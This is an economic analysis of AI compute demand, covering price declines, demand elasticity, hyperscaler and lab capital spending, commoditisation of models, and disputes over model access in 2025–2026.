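The history of ordinary computers supports both sides. The cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000. That share fell after the dot-com crash, even though computing kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that the market had become saturated, since someone who already has a smartphone gains little from a second one.

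Epoch AI adds that better algorithms can make the largest training runs more worthwhile. The formula above misses this "performance effect" because it counts only more of the same tasks. Epoch AI expects DeepSeek's main innovations in V3, such as compressed attention, to keep working at larger scales than anyone has tried. A company with a huge cluster would then get a better model than it had planned for, and might find an even larger cluster worth buying. Distillation gives the leader much less reason to buy one, because it mostly helps others reach a level the leader has already passed.

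The performance effect isn't automatic, however. Returns to compute diminish, so a developer whose new method is worth ten times the compute will improve its model less with its next tenfold increase in chips than it would have without the method. Buying those chips makes sense if the smaller improvement is worth more money, perhaps because it lets a model finish jobs it used to fail, or if the new method works best in large runs.

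### How fast prices have fallen

In a separate study, Epoch AI took scores that leading models had reached on six benchmarks and tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match each one. The price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. For example, matching GPT-4 on the science test GPQA cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024. GPT-4 had scored only 33% on this test, not much better than guessing, so later models could match it easily.

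*The Price of Progress* (2025), from the MIT FutureTech research group, finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year. It attributes only about threefold a year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and economic forces such as competition. But over the same period, running the best models on the benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

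*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates the slowest price decline, using 21,024 posted prices and a capability score for each model. At constant capability, prices per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. All of that fall happened in 2025, mostly when new models entered the market. The price of any one model barely changed after its release.

| Series | What it follows | Yearly fall in price |
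|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest model that reaches a fixed score | 50-fold (median) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Fixed benchmark performance | 5- to 10-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | The part due to better algorithms | About 3-fold |
| Zhu | All models, at constant capability | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu | The same models from month to month | 1.07-fold |

Epoch AI and Zhu measure different things, and they also cover different periods. Epoch AI's prices end in February 2025, a month after Zhu's begin. Even when Zhu tracked only the cheapest model that was capable enough, as Epoch AI does, the price fell just 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year, so price declines may have slowed.

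A price per token can also mislead if newer models use more tokens for the same job. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen at all. But that result relies on token counts measured only once, in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. Zhu cites a rival estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and says the new data can't be used to test it.

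For total compute, k is the factor by which operations per task fall, so the threefold figure is the most relevant. Tadepalli estimates 3.22 for open-weight models, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. With a k of 3 and an ε of 1.3, efficiency would raise total compute by 39% a year. Someone who used Epoch AI's 50-fold price fall as k would predict that compute more than triples each year.

### Estimates of the elasticity

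The best direct estimates of ε come from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to models run by many companies. Several companies often host the same open-weight model, so the researchers could measure how a host's traffic changed when its price changed relative to the others'. Two versions of the analysis gave elasticities of 1.08 and 1.11.

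These figures are too high to use as ε in the formula. When one host cuts its price, some of its new traffic comes from competing hosts and doesn't add to total use. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically. Demirer and colleagues say the whole market's elasticity must be substantially smaller, and they conclude the Jevons paradox probably doesn't hold in the short run. It might still hold in the long run, because a company may take months to build a product around a cheaper model.

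OpenRouter's *State of AI* (2026) finds that models priced 10% lower are used only 0.5–0.7% more. That would put ε below 0.1, but the comparison understates ε because better models tend to cost more and attract more customers. It also reports that people found many more uses for some models once they became very cheap. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds an ε above 1, but in a simulated market, so the result depends on assumptions about how customers behave.

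*The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports more recent data from Ramp, a platform that companies use to manage their spending. The average price American businesses on the platform paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. The top 1% of spenders, who bring in about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. An ε below 1 would make spending fall along with prices. But the average price fell partly because companies moved their staff to smaller models to save money, so the wish to spend less also helped lower the price.

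The available estimates therefore suggest that ε is probably below 1 over weeks or months. Nobody appears to have a reliable estimate for periods of several years, which matter most for decisions about building chip factories and data centres.

### Growth that would have happened anyway

Demand for AI can also grow because models improve or more people hear about them, which raises A in the formula. Suppose A grows fourfold a year, methods improve threefold and ε is 0.7. Efficiency alone would cut total compute by 28% a year, but with the growth in A, total compute rises 2.9-fold. An observer who saw efficiency and compute rise together might attribute the growth in compute to the Jevons effect, although compute would have grown fourfold without the better methods.

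Mint makes this leap when it says the growth in demand after DeepSeek's release demonstrates the paradox. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans gives a different reason for the shortage of computing capacity in early 2026. Models had suddenly become good enough for software development, and programmers wanted to use them. Lower prices may have added to demand, but a cheap model that couldn't program would not have had the same effect.

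There is some evidence of a rebound. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites Meta's finding that its AI systems used more electricity in total despite becoming more efficient, because the efficiency gains encouraged new uses. Demirer and colleagues found that most new model launches on OpenRouter didn't noticeably change the growth of total use, but two cheap, fast models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, seemed to attract new use without taking much from existing models. Some programming tools offered the xAI model free, so its launch shows that people will use a lot more AI when it is free, but is weaker evidence about the effect of an ordinary price cut.

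### Where demand might stop growing

Epoch AI says the rebound could end once nearly everyone has a good model for routine tasks. After that, halving the compute per task will mainly halve the compute people use. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that reasoning models have no such saturation point, because more compute always produces a better answer. But customers don't always want a better answer. Demirer and colleagues found that even at the 90th percentile of use, customers chose models well below the most capable ones available. On Ramp's platform, the leading models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September.

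If AI replaces paid work, demand for compute could take a long time to saturate. In the United States, wages and other pay make up about 60% of GDP, while spending on computing hardware makes up about 0.6%. Epoch AI calculates that spending on compute could grow 100-fold if AI could do all the work people do and companies spent as much on it as they now spend on labour.

In that case ε wouldn't be constant. Suppose a company pays people $20 for each of a million tasks, and a model could do each one equally well for $30 of compute. If efficiency gains halve the model's cost to $15, the company can switch all million tasks to it. If they halve the cost again to $7.50, there are no more of these tasks to switch, so the company's total compute use halves unless it finds new uses. The same efficiency gain can therefore raise demand for compute in one industry and reduce it in another, depending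 on whether AI is just becoming cheap enough to do the work there.

### What chip owners gain

Factories can't produce many more chips at short notice, so suppose the number of chips is fixed and better methods let each one do k times as many tasks. To sell them all, the owners have to lower the price per task to k^(−1/ε) of its old level. Each chip then earns k^(1−1/ε) times as much as before. For a tenfold efficiency gain:

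| Elasticity (ε) | Earnings per chip | Price per task | Tasks a fixed budget buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.37 times | Falls 96% | 27 times as many |
| 1.3 | 1.7 times | Falls 83% | 5.9 times as many |

With an ε of 1.3, chips become more valuable, as Nvidia's defenders predicted. A public programme with a fixed budget could rent only 59% as many chips as before. A small company that rents chips also pays more for each one, but it can do almost six times as much work for the same money. It therefore depends less on the largest owners if it needs AI only for a fixed goal, such as translating its records, but it gains no advantage over a competitor whose chips have improved by the same factor.

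A chip owner's power to deny others compute depends on how concentrated ownership is, not on how strong demand is. If a hundred companies each owned 1% of the chips, all of them would earn 70% more, but none could stop a customer from renting elsewhere. A single company that owned every chip could cut off anyone, whether ε was 0.7 or 1.3.

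## Gigawatt data centres as evidence of what developers believe

Few people outside the leading companies know how well the largest training runs work, but anyone can see how much those companies are building. A common argument treats the building as evidence:

1. The companies that know most about AI are spending their own money on larger and larger clusters.
2. They wouldn't do this if better methods had made scale unnecessary.
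3. They must therefore believe that more training compute will keep producing better models, and they are probably right, since they know most.

### What the companies plan to spend

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks capital spending, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. The four largest builders of data centres raised their plans for 2026 during the first half of the year and have roughly kept to them since:

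| Plan for 2026 ($ billion) | In January | In July | In October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | Over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Total | Over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Not all of this pays for AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter. But the total is growing fast, and Bank of America expects it to reach about $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

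DeepSeek's R1 didn't interrupt this growth. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. They spent $257 billion in the first nine months of 2025, when R1 was widely known, and $497 billion in the same months of 2026 (*Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*).

OpenAI's plans have moved up and down:

| Date | Amount | What it covers |
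|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Computing deals over eight years |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Compute up to 2030 |
| July 2026, press report | $750 billion | Compute up to 2030 |
| July 2026, company presentation | $856 billion | Compute and infrastructure, 2026–2030 |
| November 2026, outside estimate | $614 billion | Known contracts up to 2030 |

The amounts come, in order, from Fortune (2025); Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026); Hess's *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (2026); Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026); and 杨's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (2026). Stan warns that part of the rise from $600 billion to $856 billion may come from a wider definition. The last estimate, by Bernstein analysts, assumes every contract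 goes ahead on time.

Individual sites have grown too. Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, at about 0.95 gigawatts. All the data centres that OpenAI used had a combined capacity of only 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, which grew to 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2025.

These figures show that R1 didn't lead companies to build less. That doesn't mean companies expect high returns from training, because efficiency can also raise demand for running models. Meta told investors it expects to make its Muse models more than ten times cheaper to run within a year, and in the same quarter it raised the lower end of its spending plan.

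### Most AI chips don't train frontier models

The best public breakdown of one developer's compute comes from the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* used it to estimate these amounts, in billions of dollars:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
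| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| Total compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |

Paying customers used at most 27% of Anthropic's compute in 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. The largest category includes Anthropic's own staff using Claude, so its share somewhat overstates the compute used for research and training.

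OpenAI seems to have moved in the opposite direction, toward inference. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 the company spent about $5 billion on research and training compute and $1.8 billion on inference, so inference was 26% of the total. Business Standard reports that inference costs quadrupled in 2025. If they started from $1.8 billion, they reached $7.2 billion. OpenAI projected spending $9 billion on research and training, which would make inference 44% of the total.

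But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose which advertisements and posts to show. If all five laboratories had split their compute as Anthropic did in early 2026, their research and training would have used at most about a third of the world's AI compute. Final training runs would have used much less, because experiments take up a large part of every developer's research budget.

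Inference is already the larger use of rented AI infrastructure. The research firm Gartner expects it to account for 55% of spending on such rentals in 2026 and 59% in 2027 (The New Indian Express' *Global AI-optimised IaaS spending to rise 96% in 2026 to $42 billion*). The rental market is only a small part of the total, but the cloud companies also cite customer demand as their reason for building. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that Amazon couldn't meet all the demand for computing in 2026 and probably wouldn't in 2027 either, according to IRIB News' *کمبود ظرفیت پردازشی؛ توسعه هوش مصنوعی کند میشود؟*.

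Amazon's cloud division had $496 billion of orders it hadn't yet delivered. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, and Bernstein puts OpenAI's agreement with Amazon at about $138 billion. If the backlog includes both, two AI developers account for about half of it. Amazon's spending then partly reflects what OpenAI and Anthropic believe, so treating it as independent evidence would count their belief twice.

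### Whose money is at risk

The four big companies were still paying mostly with their own money in 2026. Their operations brought in $498 billion in the first nine months, just enough to cover their $497 billion of capital spending. Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back shares, on which they had spent more than $66 billion in the same months of 2025. Together with Amazon, Microsoft and the cloud company Oracle, they also borrowed $218 billion by selling bonds. A company that borrows to make a bad investment still bears the loss, because it has to repay the debt.

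Many of their shareholders were less confident. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results. Shareholders see less of the technical evidence than the developers do, but have less reason to keep an AI project going.

OpenAI depends much more on outside funding. It expects revenue of $840 billion from 2026 to 2030, less than the $856 billion it plans to spend on compute and infrastructure alone. Other costs of $262 billion would leave it $278 billion short, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*.

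Some of the money comes from the companies that sell the hardware. Nvidia agreed in 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which in turn committed to buying Nvidia's chips, as the investor Tunguz describes. By February 2026 Nvidia was about to complete a $30 billion investment. Anthropic could receive up to $42 billion in financing from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon (UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*).

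A supplier risks less than these amounts suggest. Suppose a chipmaker invests $30 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products, and these cost $9 billion to make. The chipmaker has in effect spent $9 billion on a $30 billion stake, so it could sensibly invest with much less confidence in AI than an investor who pays the full price.

Fixed commitments are much better evidence of what a developer believes than contracts it can leave or a total it revises every few months, as OpenAI does. About 80% of the $518 billion that Anthropic had committed by September is non-cancelable or payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity (CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*). Most of the rest was for chips owned by SpaceX, xAI's parent company. Anthropic has since expanded those agreements from a maximum of $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion,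 but from early 2027 it can leave them with 90 days' notice.

### How little a company needs to believe

A company can build a huge cluster while thinking that more training compute will probably be a waste. Suppose the cluster costs $50 billion. If the extra training compute matters, the cluster is worth V, which includes the customers the company would otherwise lose to competitors. If it doesn't matter, the company can still recover R by serving customers or renting out the chips. If p is the probability that it matters, building pays when

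p × V + (1 − p) × R > $50 billion

p > ($50 billion − R)/(V − R)

The table shows the lowest p at which the company would build:

| Value if extra training compute matters (V) | Chips worthless otherwise | $30 billion recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 50% | 29% |
| $400 billion | 12.5% | 5% |

A company in the bottom right corner would build even if it were 90% sure that the extra training compute would be useless. Fear of falling behind raises V, and a good rental market raises R.

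AI developers could plausibly be motivated by both a belief about what compute can do and a fear of competitors. Anthropic's business plan, for example, relies on AI that improves AI, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

xAI has already shown how much a company can recover. In 2026 it agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Its own large models had been disappointing for their size. Rental prices for AI chips were rising, so xAI could earn money from the cluster without making its own training runs pay off.

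### Spending that does point to training

Some large data centres are hard to explain unless the developer wants to train models. A conventional training run needs its chips close together, whereas copies of a finished model can serve users from many data centres. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. xAI is aiming for the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s at Colossus 2, 14 to 35 times as many. If xAI keeps most of them on a single training run, that will be better evidence that it believes in training than the same number of chips spread over twenty cities.

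The size of a site doesn't prove what its developer believes about compute, because a big site can also serve customers, as xAI's deal with Anthropic suggests. A lack of giant sites wouldn't show that developers had lost faith in compute either, since reinforcement learning consists largely of generating answers, which a developer can do at several sites.

How a developer divides scarce compute is better evidence of what it believes. Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more compute than it could supply. In the first half of 2026, each dollar of compute it used to serve paying customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue. An extra dollar might have brought in less, but Anthropic still spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use, five times as much as a year before. A company that cared only about immediate sales would have used more of its chips to serve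 customers. This is the best evidence that Anthropic expects research compute to pay off, though much of that compute may go to experiments rather than larger final training runs.

OpenAI's forecasts suggest something similar for a few years. According to a press report quoted in Instapundit's *HEY, BIG SPENDER*, OpenAI expected to spend just over $25 billion on training in 2026 and $121 billion on research compute in 2028, with slightly more in 2029 and a drop in 2030. This is a second-hand account of a forecast made for investors, and the 2028 figure may cover more than the 2026 one. If the report is right, OpenAI doesn't plan to raise its research spending indefinitely.

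Fear of competitors is the hardest motive to rule out, because it leads companies to buy the same clusters and run the same experiments as a belief in scale would. The best test would be to see what a company does when its competitors slow down. It should cut its plans if it builds mainly out of fear, and keep going if it expects high returns. Anthropic says it won't slow its own progress unless the whole industry does, which is consistent with either fear or a belief that scale will work.

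### The revenue needed to pay for it

Sceptics doubt that customers will ever pay enough. The consulting firm Bain estimates that the industry will spend $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion on computing capacity by 2030 and will need $6 trillion in annual revenue by 2031 to support it. Rzeczpospolita reports that existing lines of business would bring in at most $1.8 trillion of that, so the rest would have to come from uncertain markets such as robotics and drug discovery. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School calculates that $9 trillion of investment by 2032 would need $3.55 trillion in annual revenue to earn a 10% return.

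The required revenue is so high partly because chips wear out or become obsolete quickly. To earn 10% a year on $100 billion of equipment that lasts n years, a company needs a yearly income, after running costs, of

$100 billion × 0.1/(1 − 1.1⁻ⁿ)

That is $23 billion if the equipment lasts six years, as Google assumes for its servers, and $12 billion if it lasts 20.

The main reply is that revenue is growing fast. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly 15 times what it had been a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure costs had quadrupled, and it made its first operating profit (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*). In the third quarter, revenue grew 45% to $16.8 billion. Rostoum, writing for CEPA, thinks a shortage of compute is a bigger danger than a bubble, because demand has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

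Anthropic would earn about $67 billion a year at its third-quarter pace, and OpenAI forecast $36 billion for 2026. Their combined $103 billion would have to grow by 80% a year for six years to reach Van Nieuwerburgh's $3.55 trillion. Other companies will earn some of that money, and both developers have recently grown faster than 80%, but few businesses keep up such growth once they are large. Anthropic's costs will also rise, because it pays for compute as suppliers deliver it. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts will average $103 billion a year.

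Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, continuing to quadruple their compute each year would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year. Spending could grow that fast from a base of about $1 trillion only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

### The fibre that nobody used

Telecoms companies made a similar bet in the late 1990s, when they laid enormous amounts of optical fibre across America and under the oceans. Many in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the first rate and eightfold at the second. Better equipment also let each fibre carry far more data, so the same traffic needed fewer fibres. Most of the new fibre was still unused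 in 2002, when two of the biggest builders, Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt.

Those companies were in the business, had access to traffic data, and backed their belief with billions of dollars. They were right that people would eventually want much more capacity, but wrong about how soon. As with AI now, efficiency was improving quickly. Equipment makers such as Lucent also lent their customers money to buy equipment, much as chipmakers now invest in AI developers.

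The biggest difference from the fibre build-out is that AI chips are in use. Customers are waiting for capacity, and rental prices rose in 2026, whereas the price of fibre capacity collapsed. The largest builders also have other profitable businesses to support them, which many telecoms companies lacked. Bernstein sees little immediate risk for the big cloud companies and worries more about specialist suppliers with expensive loans if the shortage eases. But unused fibre could stay in the ground for a decade until people needed it, while a chip bought too early may be obsolete by then.

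Today's developers have better evidence than a rumour about traffic, since they can see the results of their own training runs. They can still misjudge a run in advance, as Meta seems to have done with Llama 4 Behemoth. Even a developer that correctly predicts how much a larger run will improve its model may be wrong about what customers will pay for the improvement.

The spending is therefore strong evidence that developers expect compute to remain valuable, and moderately good evidence that Anthropic, at least, expects research compute to be worth the money. It is much weaker evidence that they are right. Someone who already thinks training returns are falling has little reason to change their mind because Amazon is building more data centres for customers. They would have good reason to reconsider if models from the new clusters clearly beat models trained with similar methods and less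 compute.

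## Customers, cheap models and where power collects

Customers are less likely to pay enough to cover the cost of the new data centres if several companies can sell them a similar model, because competition pushes the price of using a model down towards the cost of running it. In this process, which economists call commoditisation, customers keep much of the saving, and the remaining profit tends to go to companies with something scarcer to sell, such as chips or a place on people's phones.

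### What a better model can charge

Suppose two companies sell models that each cost $1 to run on a certain job, and the leader's result is worth $10 to the customer. The follower will sell for as little as $1. The leader can charge that much plus whatever its better result is worth:

highest price = follower's price + (value of leader's result − value of follower's result)

| Value of the follower's result | Leader's highest price | Leader's profit per job |
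|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1 | $0 |
| $9 | $2 | $1 |
| $5 | $6 | $5 |
| $0 | $10 | $9 |

In the last row, nobody would buy the follower's useless result even for $1, so the leader can charge the full $10.

The leader's profit therefore depends on how much better its model is at the customer's own job, which a benchmark may measure poorly. The same company can sell a commodity to customers whose tasks take an hour and a near-monopoly product to customers whose tasks take weeks.

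A chip shortage changes who gets the money. If two models are equally good but there are only enough chips for half the jobs, the price rises until customers give up on the other half. The sellers then bid against each other for chips, and most of the increase goes to the chip suppliers. A phone maker can profit in a similar way if most people use whichever assistant comes with their phone, because model developers then have to compete to supply it.

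### Three cents or three dollars

In the summer of 2026, Artificial Analysis found that a complex task cost $0.03 with DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $3.15, or 105 times as much, with Claude Fable 5, according to Business Standard. The two models aren't equally good, though. V4 Flash ranks below the larger Chinese models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max.

Paying the extra $3.12 makes sense for some customers. If a failed job wastes an hour of an employee's time, worth $60, Fable 5 is the better buy when its failure rate is at least 5.2 percentage points lower than the cheaper model's. If a failure costs only $1, the cheaper model is always the better buy.

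Part of the difference probably comes from running costs. Anthropic earns about $6.80 in revenue per dollar of compute used for paying customers. At that ratio, the work would cost Anthropic about 46 cents, still 15 times DeepSeek's price. This estimate is rough because the ratio is an average across all of Anthropic's models and mostly predates Fable 5.

Customers can also divide a job between the two. Dermot McGrath, who runs a consultancy in Shanghai, told Business Standard that he uses Anthropic's Claude Code to plan his research on hundreds of companies, then hands the work to DeepSeek. Suppose the plan and each of 100 company searches take as much work as the test job. The whole job would cost $318 with Fable 5 alone, or $6.15 with Fable 5 for the plan and the cheaper model for the searches. Anthropic would keep the planning, where quality matters most, but lose 99% of the revenue.

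AI models are closer to being a commodity in China than anywhere else. According to The Straits Times, Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence counts more than 1,100 large language models there and thinks the price war could keep the industry unprofitable until 2030. ByteDance earns the most from its chatbot app, while DeepSeek and Tencent offer theirs for free. Lea says ByteDance has offered video generation at 99% below the going rate.

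Discounts like that may push prices below running cost, so they are weak evidence of what it costs to run a model. ByteDance can afford them because it earns money from advertising. Alibaba also rents out computing power, so a popular open-weight model can bring it customers even if the model itself earns nothing. A developer that sells only models has no such income to cover the discounts.

The most widely quoted figure for Chinese models' share outside China comes from OpenRouter, where Chinese open-weight models had around 30% of the market, mainly in programming and role-play, according to a January 2026 report in Mint. OpenRouter makes it easy to switch between models, so it probably attracts customers who care about price. The figure wouldn't include a bank with a yearly Anthropic contract. If the 30% is a share of tokens and Chinese models cost a tenth as much per token, they would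 bring in only about 4% of the revenue. The figure predates Kimi K3 and V4 Flash, so the share may have grown.

### Who keeps the money

Anthropic's results are the best evidence that the top of the market isn't yet a commodity. Its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, the same months in which Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash were released. It earned $6.80 for each dollar of compute, which it couldn't have done if it had been forced to sell at running cost.

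Chinese competition may still have held prices down. Kai-Fu Lee, whose company 01.ai sells services based on open models, told Business Standard that without the Chinese models OpenAI and Anthropic would be "laughing all the way to the bank". Lee has an interest in saying so, but the formula for the highest price the leader can charge supports his claim, because a better or cheaper follower always lowers that price.

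Anthropic also passes much of its revenue to its suppliers. Of every $100 it received in the first half of 2026, it spent about $15 on compute to serve paying customers, up to $4 on compute for free use, and at least $37 on compute for training, research and internal use. It can't easily cut the $37, because customers would stop paying extra for its models if a competitor's became as good. So competition between developers can enrich the companies that sell compute even while the price of the best models stays high.

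Nvidia collects a large share of this money. Its revenue reached $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, up from $96.2 billion in the previous quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) puts Nvidia's net income at $65.3 billion, nearly four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, so each dollar it spent making its products brought in about $4 of revenue.

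Nvidia may have to share more of this with its own suppliers. Its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and it attributes the latest increase mainly to multi-year contracts for memory. It expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the next quarter. Memory makers may be starting to profit from a memory shortage.

Nvidia's high profits are good evidence that chips are scarce, but they depend on customers who are spending well ahead of their own revenue, partly with investors' money. If AI earns less than those investors expect, orders could fall quickly.

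Nvidia profits from selling chips, but buyers control what runs on them. Ownership is also spreading. The largest cloud companies accounted for 56% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the latest quarter, down from about 69% a year earlier, judging by the reported growth rates. Smaller cloud companies, manufacturers and other businesses bought the rest, though some of them may rent most of their chips to a few large developers.

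A developer without enough chips can't turn demand into revenue. According to Mint, Zhipu limited sales of its coding product in January 2026 to 20% of their previous level because users had overwhelmed its servers. Chip and cloud suppliers can profit whichever model customers choose. *Chinese AI rivalry threatens US model margins, not its ecosystem*, an opinion article in The Business Times, argues that cheaper models should increase demand across the rest of the industry. That would protect chip suppliers only if use grows faster than the compute per task falls, which is uncertain.

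### Which came first, the customers or the model?

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it had no search engine, phone or social network to promote it through. Google had far more customers and a head start in research, having invented the Transformer. OpenAI still got ahead by turning a good model into a product that people wanted. Subscriptions from its new users, along with investors' money, then paid for far more compute.

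Apple started from the opposite position, with customers but no leading model. In January 2026 it agreed to base its next models on Google's Gemini, which it called "the most capable foundation" in a joint statement published by Google (2026). According to TechBriefly (2026), Apple had also tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the deal isn't exclusive. The same article cites earlier reports that put the price at about $1 billion. Having three possible suppliers presumably helped Apple negotiate, though it still chose on quality.

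Apple kept the relationship with its users. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, said that Siri doesn't use the Gemini app, Google Search or any model that Google offers its own customers (Miller, 2026, *Craig Federighi details Apple's collaboration with Google for Siri AI*). The new Siri, which shipped with iOS 27, can draw on a user's mail and messages (HotHardware, *Apple Releases iOS 27 And macOS 27 Golden Gate*).

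An older deal between the two companies shows how valuable those users are. In 2022 Google paid Apple $20 billion to be the default search engine in Apple's Safari browser, or 36% of what Google earned from searches there (MacRumors' *Google Paid Apple $20 Billion in 2022* (2024)). That implies Google earned about $56 billion from those searches. Google pays Apple in the search deal because it gets to show advertisements to Apple's users, whereas Apple pays Google in the Siri deal because Google supplies the technology without getting the users.

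Courts can limit how much a company gains from default placement. In 2025 a US judge barred Google from signing exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome or the Gemini app, according to the US Department of Justice, so Google can't pay a phone maker to exclude its rivals. Google can still pay for placement, according to MacRumors' *Court Allows Google-Apple Search Deal to Continue With Conditions* (2025), so a rich company can still outbid a small one.

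Meta is the clearest evidence that having many users doesn't by itself produce a leading model. Llama 4 was a disappointment despite the reach of Meta's social platforms, but advertising revenue from those platforms helped pay for the researchers and data centres behind the company's recovery in 2026.

Apple and Meta both had customers and needed a better model. Apple reportedly paid about $1 billion, while Meta committed about a hundred times as much, though Meta's data centres also serve its other products and will train its future models. Even so, a company that already has customers can get a strong model quite cheaply as long as several developers are willing to sell one.

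### Who can withdraw access

A company that relies on someone else's model risks losing it. Cursor, a popular programming tool, had offered OpenAI's models for nearly four years when SpaceX, which also owns xAI, bought it for $60 billion in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end Cursor's access on 12 November and supply no new models in the meantime. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to respect its terms, because Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them. The Forbes report it cited was about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

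SpaceX had one of the world's largest AI data centres and its own Grok models, but neither gave it any right to OpenAI's models. The threat to cut off Cursor was also weaker than it looked. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that programmers could have connected Cursor to OpenAI with their own accounts at standard prices. Cursor also offered models from other developers.

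OpenAI never carried out the threat. It extended access at the deadline and on 2 December announced a new agreement that gives the tool, now called Grok Build, access to the whole GPT-6 family. The agreement includes stronger protections on the use of the models' outputs. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* notes that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

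Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays two guesses from TechCrunch about why OpenAI changed its mind. OpenAI may not have wanted to lose a popular tool's customers before selling shares to the public, and SpaceX may hope to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it already does to Anthropic. Nobody has confirmed either guess. If both are right, OpenAI had bargaining power from its model, and SpaceX had it from its customers and chips, but none of these was enough to dictate terms.

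On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government went further and ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to selected partners in cyber defence. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

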